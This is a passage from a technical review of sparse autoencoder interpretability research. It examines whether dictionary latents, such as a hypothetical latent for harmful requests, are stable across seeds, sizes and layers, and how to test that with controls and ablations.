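All five claims about the danger latent depend on the assumption that it reflects something in the chat model. But the latent comes from a dictionary trained from random initial weights on one sample of text, with a size and sparsity that the researchers chose. If a second training run on the same activations produced no such latent, the first might still have found a feature of the model, or it might have found only one of many ways to decompose the activations.

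To test whether a feature belongs to the model or to the tool that found it, researchers can retrain the dictionary from different random starting weights, or change its size or sparsity. They can run the same pipeline on an untrained copy of the model with random weights and see whether similar latents appear. They can also test a latent's label on unseen texts, including hard negatives.

### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

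The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run has no special relation to latent 500 in another. The simplest remedy is to pair each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity. Several latents may then end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching rules this out by looking for the permutation $\pi$ that maximizes the total similarity

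$$\sum_{i} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder vectors of the two dictionaries. The Hungarian algorithm finds this permutation without trying them all.

Suppose one dictionary has latents A and B, and the other has P and Q. The similarities are 0.9 for A and P, 0.8 for A and Q, 0.85 for B and P, and 0.1 for B and Q. A and B are both closest to P. Pairing A with P and B with Q gives a total similarity of 1.0, while pairing A with Q and B with P gives 1.65. The algorithm picks the second option, even though A is closer to P than to Q. Such conflicts seem to be uncommon in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods selected almost the same set of matched latents.

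The criterion for a match matters more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the latents twice, once by their decoder vectors and once by their encoder vectors, which determine when a latent fires. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this measure alongside two looser ones, the average of the best cosines and the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. The paper also ignores the sign of the cosine, which is lenient because a latent that adds $d$ to the reconstruction and one that adds $-d$ have opposite effects.

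### What chance would produce

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, and 16,384 is a common dictionary size for it. The cosine of two random directions then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. The largest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about

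$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 16384}{2304}} \approx 0.09$$

with a given one. (The formula overshoots a little, and the true average is nearer 0.08.)

The common threshold of 0.7 is far above that, but it is a loose test of whether two vectors are the same. Two vectors that just meet it are about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

The calculation treats all 2,304 dimensions alike, although real activations are concentrated in some directions and a dictionary puts its latents there. If the random directions have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along their main axes, the number that matters is closer to

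$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals 2,304 if all the variances are equal and can be much smaller otherwise. With an effective dimension of 100, the best of 16,384 unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.4. As it happens, 0.4 is the threshold that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used for Gemma 2 2B, against 0.7 for GPT-2. They picked both values by looking at which latents improved another dictionary's reconstruction, so the choice has a rationale, but it does not measure chance.

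That requires an empirical null control. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. But a random rotation also moves latents into directions where the activations barely vary, so this control is not much harder to beat than the calculation. A stricter control would draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew the starting vectors of some of their dictionaries this way in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

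Lim and colleagues also found that matched latents fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between the activations of matched pairs was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidate. This is better evidence than cosine similarity that the pairs belong together.

Dictionaries trained from the same random seed may produce false matches, because their decoder vectors may not move far from where they start. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and these did nearly as well on standard tests as unconstrained ones. Two vectors that each keep a cosine of 0.8 with a common starting point, and otherwise differ at random, have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public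 collection, started from the same seed. Matches between these dictionaries, particularly across layers, could therefore come partly from the shared seed.

### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open research model. Both dictionaries saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. By the strict criterion, they shared 42% of their latents. After seven more runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other dictionary. Many of these latents had convincing labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its matched latent in the other run was 0.10.

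In a reply of sorts, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that most of this instability is avoidable. They measure the average cosine after one-to-one matching and reach 0.80 on Pythia 160M. The published results as a whole vary widely:

| Source | Dictionary | Criterion | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
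| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Same partner, encoder and decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Same as above | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, several sizes | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,384 latents | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75%, averaged over 95 other runs |
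| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 latents | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |

The spread comes partly from the criteria and partly from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as a dictionary gets larger and rises with longer training. Stability also varies with sparsity. Many recent dictionaries use the TopK design, which drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations on each input. Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and 3% with $k = 256$. With $k = 256$, most latents had stopped firing, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

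It is unclear which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues got the highest consistency from TopK and a close variant, while Paulo and Belrose found the older ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency before comparing them, so their results show what is attainable but probably overstate the consistency that someone tuning for another goal would get.

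Their breakdown by frequency raises more doubt about the danger latent. Latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, while the most frequent ones averaged 0.96. Requests for bomb-making instructions are rare in ordinary text, so a latent for them may well be among the least reproducible unless the training data contain many such requests.

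The amount of training data affects which features a dictionary learns, and the usual quality scores can miss this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on reduced data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, but only 2.2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion. With 50 million, 28.9% did. Even these figures may be too high, because the runs may have started from the same weights, which would make matches more likely. In two of three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list for a related dictionary, the matched latents have the same index number in both runs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

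Instability matters less if the unstable latents do little, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2's activations and estimated the probability that each latent would have a close match in another run. Most latents recurred either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. The unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings.

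### Changing the size

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. To test whether these latents carried new information, the researchers added them to the smallest dictionary, and its reconstruction error fell by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure". GPT-2 evidently represents something about the phrase, but a researcher using only the smallest dictionary would not have found a latent for it.

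The other latents in a larger dictionary are mostly variants of those in the smaller one. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate latents for the letters, the digits and encoded text.

A sparse autoencoder can also merge two features into one latent. Suppose a model represents blue and square along perpendicular unit directions $b$ and $s$, and both have strength 1 when it reads about a blue square. Two latents would incur a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent with direction $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$ needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is about 1.41. A large dictionary has room for a latent for every combination of color and shape, and using them lowers the penalty. Leask and colleagues found some evidence of this by training another sparse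 autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a large dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. These decompositions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

Absorption is harder to notice. A dictionary may have a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The specific latent can also encode that the word starts with L, so the general one can stay at zero on "lion", which again lowers the penalty. The general latent then looks right on most examples but fails to activate on arbitrary exceptions. In the chat model, a latent for harmful requests might not activate on requests about bombs because a bomb latent had absorbed them. If the researchers then ablated the general latent and the model still refused to explain bombs, they might wrongly conclude that refusal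 does not depend on recognizing harm.

### Random weights and hard negatives

A latent can recur in every run without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A language model labeled 100 latents per dictionary, then used each label to judge whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens.

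In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models. Scores fell to near chance in another control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The likely reason is that random weights still produce different activations for "bomb" and "boat", so a dictionary can find a latent for the word "bomb" in a model that has learned nothing about bombs.

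Trained and random models did differ in how widely a latent's activation spread across tokens. If a share $p_t$ of the activation falls on token $t$, the entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$ is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and grows as the activation spreads over more. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore don't deny that dictionaries find learned features, only that good label scores show it. The test for the danger latent is whether a dictionary for the randomized model has a latent that separates harmful from harmless requests equally well when both contain the same words.

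Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the model, either by freezing its decoder or encoder at random values or by keeping the decoder close to its random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, these dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of targeted edits, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Passing a standard intervention benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary found the model's own features.

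The version that stays near its random start can still partly align with true features, though. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that start. The experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied as they do in real text. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

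Hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the labeled category but fall outside it, test whether a latent's label is accurate. If a latent labeled "requests for harmful instructions" really fires on any mention of weapons, the label will still predict its behavior almost perfectly on 100 harmful requests about weapons and 100 random texts, because random texts seldom mention weapons. With 100 passages of military history that mention weapons in place of the random texts, the label is right only half the time. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe checking whether the same label fits unrelated latents equally well. A label that passes both tests may still describe a latent that a random model would also have, such as one for the word "bomb", so these tests do not replace the random-model control.

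### If several dictionaries are equally valid

Some researchers accept the instability but argue that it is not a defect. On this view, different dictionaries can both be accurate, just as a city can be accurately divided by postal code or by school district. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting a dictionary as one of several valid approximate decompositions, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

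Geometry gives this reply some force. Take three perpendicular directions $u$, $v$ and $w$, and a second set:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2u+2v-w), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-u+2v+2w), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2u-v+2w).$$

These are also perpendicular unit vectors, and they span exactly the same space. Yet no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no match. Sparsity normally favors the set that describes most inputs with a single active latent. If the activations fill the space without such a pattern, the random seed determines which set is learned. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in their unstable latents. Individual latents rarely recurred across runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run.

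A result about a specified direction holds regardless of how researchers found the direction. For example, they might give the vector $d$ and show that ablating heads 3 and 7 removes it from the residual stream, or test whether $d$ persists from layer 10 to layer 20. Calling $d$ *the* danger feature is doubtful, though, because another run might have given a somewhat different direction that passes the same tests. Claims that two models share a feature can still hold if they are restated as claims about subspaces.

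Claims that rest on the absence of a matching latent are the weakest, and most evidence for exclusivity and creation is of this kind. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two dictionaries for the same model, 58% of latents had no match. Anyone who thought the dictionaries came from different models would have counted all of those latents as differences between the models. Researchers also can't reliably count a model's features, or list all of them to prove that the model will never lie.

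### What would settle whether a preferred dictionary exists

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case for a preferred dictionary. Suppose every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ directions, the directions are distinct enough, and the features occur in all combinations and with varied strengths. Then a dictionary of any size needs at least $K$ active latents on some inputs to describe all the activations exactly, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$ on some inputs. An exact dictionary with $M$ latents, at most $K$ of them active at once, must be the original one, apart from the order of its latents.

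The theorem is consistent with the blue-square example, where one merged latent replaced two. That latent is exact only when blue and square are equally strong, and the theorem assumes that strengths vary. Real dictionaries only approximate the activations, so merging can still be worthwhile when strengths vary. A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and inexact. These should still recover the most common features if the number of active latents is right, and larger dictionaries should keep those features and add rarer ones.

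Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match at 0.7 in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, while the figure for principal component analysis, an older method, never exceeded 15%. In some cases splitting reversed. For example, a latent for the initial letter "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. This dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest, so splitting may come partly from overly tight sparsity.

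Results from embedding models may not hold for chat models, and latents that match across dictionary sizes may not match across seeds. A direct test would be to train dictionaries of increasing size on one chat model, with several seeds at each size and the sparsity tuned each time. The number of recurring latents is more informative than their share. If the share fell from 60% of 10,000 latents to 30% of 40,000, the number would still have doubled, as the theory predicts. It would be evidence against the theory if the number leveled off while the dictionaries kept growing, or if latents that recurred at one size disappeared at the next and never returned.

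Recurrence across runs would not be enough to show that a latent belongs to the model, because it might come from the text. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will converge on the same latents given enough data and successful training, but they assume that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, which is the point in dispute. The recurring latents should also be largely absent from dictionaries for a randomized copy of the model, and editing them should have narrower and more predictable effects than editing other directions in the same subspace. If all directions in the subspace did equally well, nothing in the model would justify preferring any of them, and claims would have to be about the subspace.

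## Claims that a feature persists across layers

If dictionaries for layers 10 to 20 of the chat model all contain a latent for harmful requests, the residual stream may be carrying one feature through all of these layers, or later layers may be recomputing it from the words of the request. It is also possible that some layer in between reads the feature and writes it again along a new direction.

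A monitor that uses a feature's layer-10 direction to detect it at layer 20 will miss the feature if its direction has changed between those layers.

Copies of a feature across layers also add nodes to circuit diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third over a few layers. With a separate dictionary for each layer, the diagram needs 13 nodes, most of them copies, while an ideal crosscoder would need only three. Merging the copies makes sense if the model really passes one feature along, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that even then the simplified causal account probably differs from what happens in the model.

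### Long decoder vectors and drifting directions

The first evidence from crosscoders came in October 2024, when Lindsey and colleagues trained one on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate sparse autoencoders, so much of what the stream contains must recur from layer to layer. The crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach a given loss.

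Lindsey and colleagues then plotted the lengths of the decoder vectors for 50 random latents. For most latents, vector length peaked at one layer and declined before and after it. The decline was sometimes abrupt, but often so gradual that the vector remained substantial at most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would produce, but they still drifted considerably, even across layers where the vectors stayed long. They concluded that the residual connections do not simply relay these features.

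A smaller experiment suggested a cause, using a crosscoder that read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Some latents had a decoder vector only for the stream, some only for the output, and some for both. For latents with both, the two vectors were only weakly aligned on average, though the alignment varied a lot. MLPs may therefore output many features in a different direction from the one those features had in the input.

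A feature's measured direction can drift between layers even when the original signal is perfectly preserved. If an MLP reads a feature along direction $d$ and adds a copy of equal strength along a perpendicular direction $d'$, the residual stream then contains $d + d'$. The direction a crosscoder learns for the feature will turn by 45 degrees, although the component along $d$ is unchanged.

Long decoder vectors are weak evidence of persistence for a similar reason. A latent's decoder vector at layer 20 is the best guess at what to add to that layer's reconstruction when the latent fires. It will be long if anything at layer 20 regularly occurs when the latent fires, which is the case under all three processes. Lindsey and colleagues, who called their results preliminary, noted that when a feature seems to build up gradually, one layer might produce it and the next might only amplify it.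 They thought circuit analysis would be the best way to check this.

Decoder vectors also average over tokens. If a feature appears only at layer 10 on half of the relevant tokens and only at layer 20 on the other half, the decoder vectors that reconstruct best have half the full length at both layers. They would have the same lengths if the feature were present at both layers on every relevant token, at half strength.

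In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each latent therefore has one direction for the whole model but a separate activation at each layer. They expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active at every later one. Most latents were active at several layers over ten million tokens, but at only one layer on a single prompt. For a given latent, the variance of the layer at which it was active was only about 1 to 10% as large for a single token as over all tokens.

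Persistence therefore has to be checked across layers on the same token. These results don't show that features fail to persist, because a feature whose representation changes between layers would move from one latent to another. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this drift with the tuned lens, a set of linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the coordinates of the last layer, and got qualitatively similar results.

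The autoencoder's design may also have contributed. In the main experiments, it kept only the 32 strongest latents per vector after the activations were rescaled. Residual stream vectors get longer with depth, so a feature with constant strength becomes weaker relative to the whole vector and may drop out of the top 32.

### Matching latents between layers

Researchers can also compare separate dictionaries, one per layer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this for Gemma 2 2B without running the model on any text. They looked for the one-to-one pairing that made the weights of two dictionaries as similar as possible. In these dictionaries a latent fires only if its input exceeds a threshold $\theta_j$, and the thresholds tend to be higher where the vectors in the stream are longer. Balagansky and colleagues therefore moved the threshold into the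 decoder vector,

$$z_j d_j = \frac{z_j}{\theta_j}\,(\theta_j d_j),$$

which leaves the reconstruction unchanged but puts the vectors on the scale of the actual activations. A language model then compared the written labels of matched latents. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

In the first ten layers, the matched latents almost never had the same meaning, partly because the early dictionaries differed a lot in sparsity. The first five had between 59 and 141 latents active per token. Dictionaries with more similar sparsity did better on a reconstruction test.

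Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activations with one layer's dictionary, replaced each latent with its match in the next layer, and decoded the result as if the next layer had produced it. From layer 10 onward this did little damage to the model's predictions, but it worked no better than reconstructing the earlier layer with its own dictionary and passing that reconstruction on. The experiment confirms that neighboring layers resemble each other but adds little evidence for the individual matches.

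In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of each latent at a layer's output by finding the most similar decoder vector in the layer's input, attention output and MLP output. If only the input contains a close match, the layer probably passed the feature on. If only one of the modules does, the feature is probably new. A match in both the input and a module suggests that the layer processed an existing feature, and a latent with no match remains unexplained. A persistence claim needs further evidence in the "processed" case, because the module may amplify the earlier copy or may write the same direction independently of it.

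They also tested the matches by intervention, at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Removing the best-matching predecessor turned off the later latent much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five best matches. The effect was smaller when several predecessors were active, which suggests that a feature can reach the next layer by more than one route. This test is much better than similarity alone, but it covers only one layer at a time. The layer could also react to the removal, so a successful result is consistent with the layer either carrying the feature forward or rewriting it.

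Laptev and colleagues follow features over longer distances by chaining the matches from layer to layer, but small changes can add up along the chain. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 18.2 degrees apart, so five rotations of that size in the same plane and direction total about 91 degrees. Each match would look excellent even though the first and last vectors were almost perpendicular.

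Both studies used Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries share a random seed, but the seed is probably not the main reason for the matches. If it were, latents with the same index number would be expected to match, and Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing latents this way gave a poor fit.

Features appear less stable across layers when compared by activations than by weights. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten million tokens and counted a latent as passing through if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a latent in the next layer. A latent for the word "panic" met this criterion at every step from layer 0 to layer 6. But more than half of all latents had no match in the next layer, and this share rose to 80% in later layers.

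Some latents have no match in the next layer because the matching threshold is strict. Others have none because dictionaries trained with different seeds learn somewhat different latents, even at the same layer. A fair baseline for the match rate between layers is therefore the match rate between two seeds at one layer. If 70% of latents have a match in a retrained dictionary and 60% have one in the next layer, few features have disappeared between the layers.

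Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's activations that its dictionary failed to reconstruct, and did not find them. However, they searched along the old directions, so they would have missed a feature that had moved to a new one. When they ablated the earlier latent of a pair, the later one changed more if the two were highly correlated, but the relationship was weak. They point out that another latent may keep the later one active after the ablation.

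### How many layers a crosscoder latent reads

A more recent study tests the decoder lengths directly. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, define two measures for a crosscoder that covers $L$ layers. Norm coherence uses the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors:

$$c^{\mathrm{n}}_j = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d^\ell_j\|_2}{\max_\ell \|d^\ell_j\|_2}.$$

It is 1 if a single layer has all the length and $L$ if all layers have equal length. Functional coherence measures how much the latent's activation depends on each layer. Let $x$ be the activations of all layers at one token, and let $M_\ell(x)$ be the same activations with layer $\ell$ set to zero. The sensitivity to that layer is

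$$S^\ell_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{z_j(x) - z_j(M_\ell(x))}{z_j(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and

$$c^{\mathrm{f}}_j = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell_j}{\max_\ell S^\ell_j}.$$

If a latent in an eight-layer crosscoder has decoder vectors of equal length, its norm coherence is 8. But if hiding the layers one at a time changes its activation by the fractions 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, its functional coherence is only 2, which is the sum (1.6) divided by the largest value (0.8).

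In a standard crosscoder for eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, Demou and colleagues found that norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to recover features that span several layers.

The proposed remedy changes the crosscoder in two ways. It builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared numbers, which ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at the others. It also hides each layer's activations 5% of the time during training, while the crosscoder still has to reconstruct them. Neither change raised functional coherence by itself, but together they roughly doubled it. In Pythia-410M, the number of latents that a language model judged to have a meaningful concept rose from 128 to 1,324. In a version of the new crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional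 coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector scored 1.0. Their norm coherences were much closer, at 6.7 and 5.8.

The measures show convincingly that decoder lengths are a poor guide to which layers a latent depends on, but not that the features themselves are confined to one or two layers. Suppose the model has the danger feature at the same strength $x$ in all eight layers. One encoder reads only the first layer, so $z = x$, and its functional coherence is 1. Another encoder averages the eight layers, so $z = x$ too, but hiding any one of them lowers the activation by an eighth, and its functional coherence is 8. The two latents come from the same model and have identical activations on every input, so the difference in functional coherence comes from the encoders.

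Redundancy can lead an encoder to read a single layer, because the encoder loses little by ignoring the other layers if they all contain the feature. The remedy's success supports this explanation, since functional coherence doubled without any change to the language model. Even high functional coherence would not show that a feature persists, because a latent can read eight layers that each compute the feature independently. Researchers need a separate readout at each layer to find out where a feature is present.

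### When an MLP changes a later latent

Matching by decoder vectors could also miss real connections. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for combinations of three latents: one in the stream before a layer (the state), one in the output of the layer's MLP (the update) and one in the stream after the layer (the target). On tokens where the state and the update were both active, they removed the update from the MLP's output and measured the change in the target:

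$$A_z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t \mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}.$$

Here $z_t$ and $\tilde z_t$ are the target's activations before and after the removal. An effect counted as strong if it was at least two standard deviations in either direction.

| | Pythia-160M, layer 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | The 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 |
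| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder vector with the state's and with the update's. In Pythia, a search for close matches would have missed most of the strong effects. In a partial check on Gemma, the result was milder, and the 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target would have included 68.2% of the strong effects.

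Of the Pythia triples with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, compared with 14.5% of all triples. However, triples with cosines this high were rare and accounted for only about 6% of the strong effects. A high cosine is therefore fairly good evidence that an MLP writes to a later latent, but a low cosine is poor evidence that it does not.

Comparing decoder vectors misses much because their cosine includes neither the update's activation $z_u$ nor the target's encoder vector $e_t$. Removing the update changes the target's input by $-z_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$, so a very active update can have a large effect even if it is only slightly aligned with $e_t$.

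The two-standard-deviation threshold for a "strong" effect may also be too low. The Pythia dictionaries keep 100 of 33,024 latents per token, so the average latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens. If it has activation $a$ whenever it fires, its standard deviation over all tokens is about $0.055a$. Two standard deviations are then only 11% of the latent's usual activation, so some of the strong effects may be modest changes to a feature that would have been active anyway.

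The study leaves the question of persistence mostly open, partly because of how it selects triples. It ranks candidates by how much the MLP changes the target. A feature that passes through the layer untouched has a change of zero and drops out, so the 88.0% does not estimate how many carried features a cosine search would miss. The main experiment also removes the update and leaves the earlier copy in place. In a smaller check, Droste and colleagues removed the state instead and found a strong effect on the update in 91.9% of 4,096 top-ranked pairs. MLP writes evidently depend on what is already in the stream, as they must if the MLP is rewriting features. The check did not measure whether the target would disappear without the state.

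A latent's decoder similarity to an earlier latent does not show that the layer in between did nothing. From the published counts, about 2,300 of the triples with strong effects in Pythia had a close match between state and target but not between update and target. Such a match is usually taken to mean that the stream carried the feature, but removing part of the MLP's output changed these target features by two standard deviations or more.

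### The break after layer 0

Decoder directions change most abruptly at the start of the model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that 86.8% of the layer-0 latents in GPT-2 small have no match at layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, while 16.0% of the layer-1 latents have no such match at layer 2. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures are 82.8% and 51.9%.

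They also compared the 50 main directions of each dictionary with those of the next, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Between layers 0 and 1, the alignment was 0.26 in GPT-2 and 0.23 in Gemma. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of an $n$-dimensional space would score about $0.85\sqrt{50/n}$, which is 0.22 for GPT-2 and 0.13 for Gemma. GPT-2's alignment between layers 0 and 1 is therefore barely above chance, but it rises above 0.9 between later layers. Gemma's alignment averages a moderate 0.51 from layer 5 onward.

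A threshold of 0.3 is very lenient. A typical random pair scores about 0.1, and the best match among many thousands of candidates will score higher. Reaching 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a feature has persisted, though failing to reach it is good evidence that a direction has changed.

A feature can persist even when its direction changes. The "panic" latent that Balcells and colleagues followed comes from the same set of GPT-2 dictionaries, and its activations at layers 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.97. GPT-2's layer-0 dictionary covers the stream before the first layer has added anything, so the break in direction between these layers separates the raw token vectors from the first processed ones. Cho and colleagues found that latents for single words kept their directions better than other latents did, with a similarity 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared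 with 4.0 for the rest. A claim that a feature persists from the first layer needs evidence other than a stable direction, because its direction will probably change.

### Telling carrying from recomputing

To show that a feature persists, researchers should first check that its readouts at every layer in the range respond to the same tokens in the same texts. The texts should include hard negatives, such as news reports about bombings. If the layer-10 latent fires on all mentions of weapons and the layer-20 latent fires only on requests for them, the feature has changed between those layers, however similar the two decoder vectors are.

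If a feature's direction changes between layers 10 and 20, researchers who claim that it persists also need a map from layer-10 directions to layer-20 directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a linear map has almost 17 million parameters and can turn any direction into any other. Researchers therefore have to fit the map on other features and check that it predicts this feature's layer-20 direction better than a map fitted on shuffled pairs does. Even an accurate map may only reflect that both layers respond to the same words. To rule this out, researchers can add a small multiple of the layer-10 direction to the layer-10 activations on harmless prompts and see whether the layer-20 activations change along the predicted direction.

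The decisive evidence comes from ablation. Let $w_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream at a given token, and let $r$ be the direction that the layer-20 readout uses. The strength of the feature at layer 20 is

$$r \cdot h_{20} = r \cdot h_{10} + \sum_{k=11}^{20} r \cdot w_k.$$

Suppose the researchers remove $z\,d$, the feature's contribution at layer 10. If they hold all the later writes $w_k$ at their original values, the strength at layer 20 falls by exactly $z\,(r \cdot d)$, which they can calculate by subtraction without running the model again. They then repeat the ablation in a real run, in which the later writes can change. Together, the two results distinguish most of the possibilities. In the table, the feature has strength 5 at layer 10, and any new direction is perpendicular to the old one.

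| What happens between layers 10 and 20 | Strength at layer 20 | After ablation, later writes fixed | After ablation, later writes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stream carries the feature unchanged | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A layer reads the feature and adds 3 along the same direction | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| A layer reads the feature and writes it along a new direction, which the readout uses | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Later layers recompute it from the words, along a new direction | 5 | 5 | 5 |
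| Layer 12 cancels the feature and layer 13 recomputes it along the old direction | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The stream carries the feature, but a backup head writes it if it is missing | 5 | 0 | 5 |

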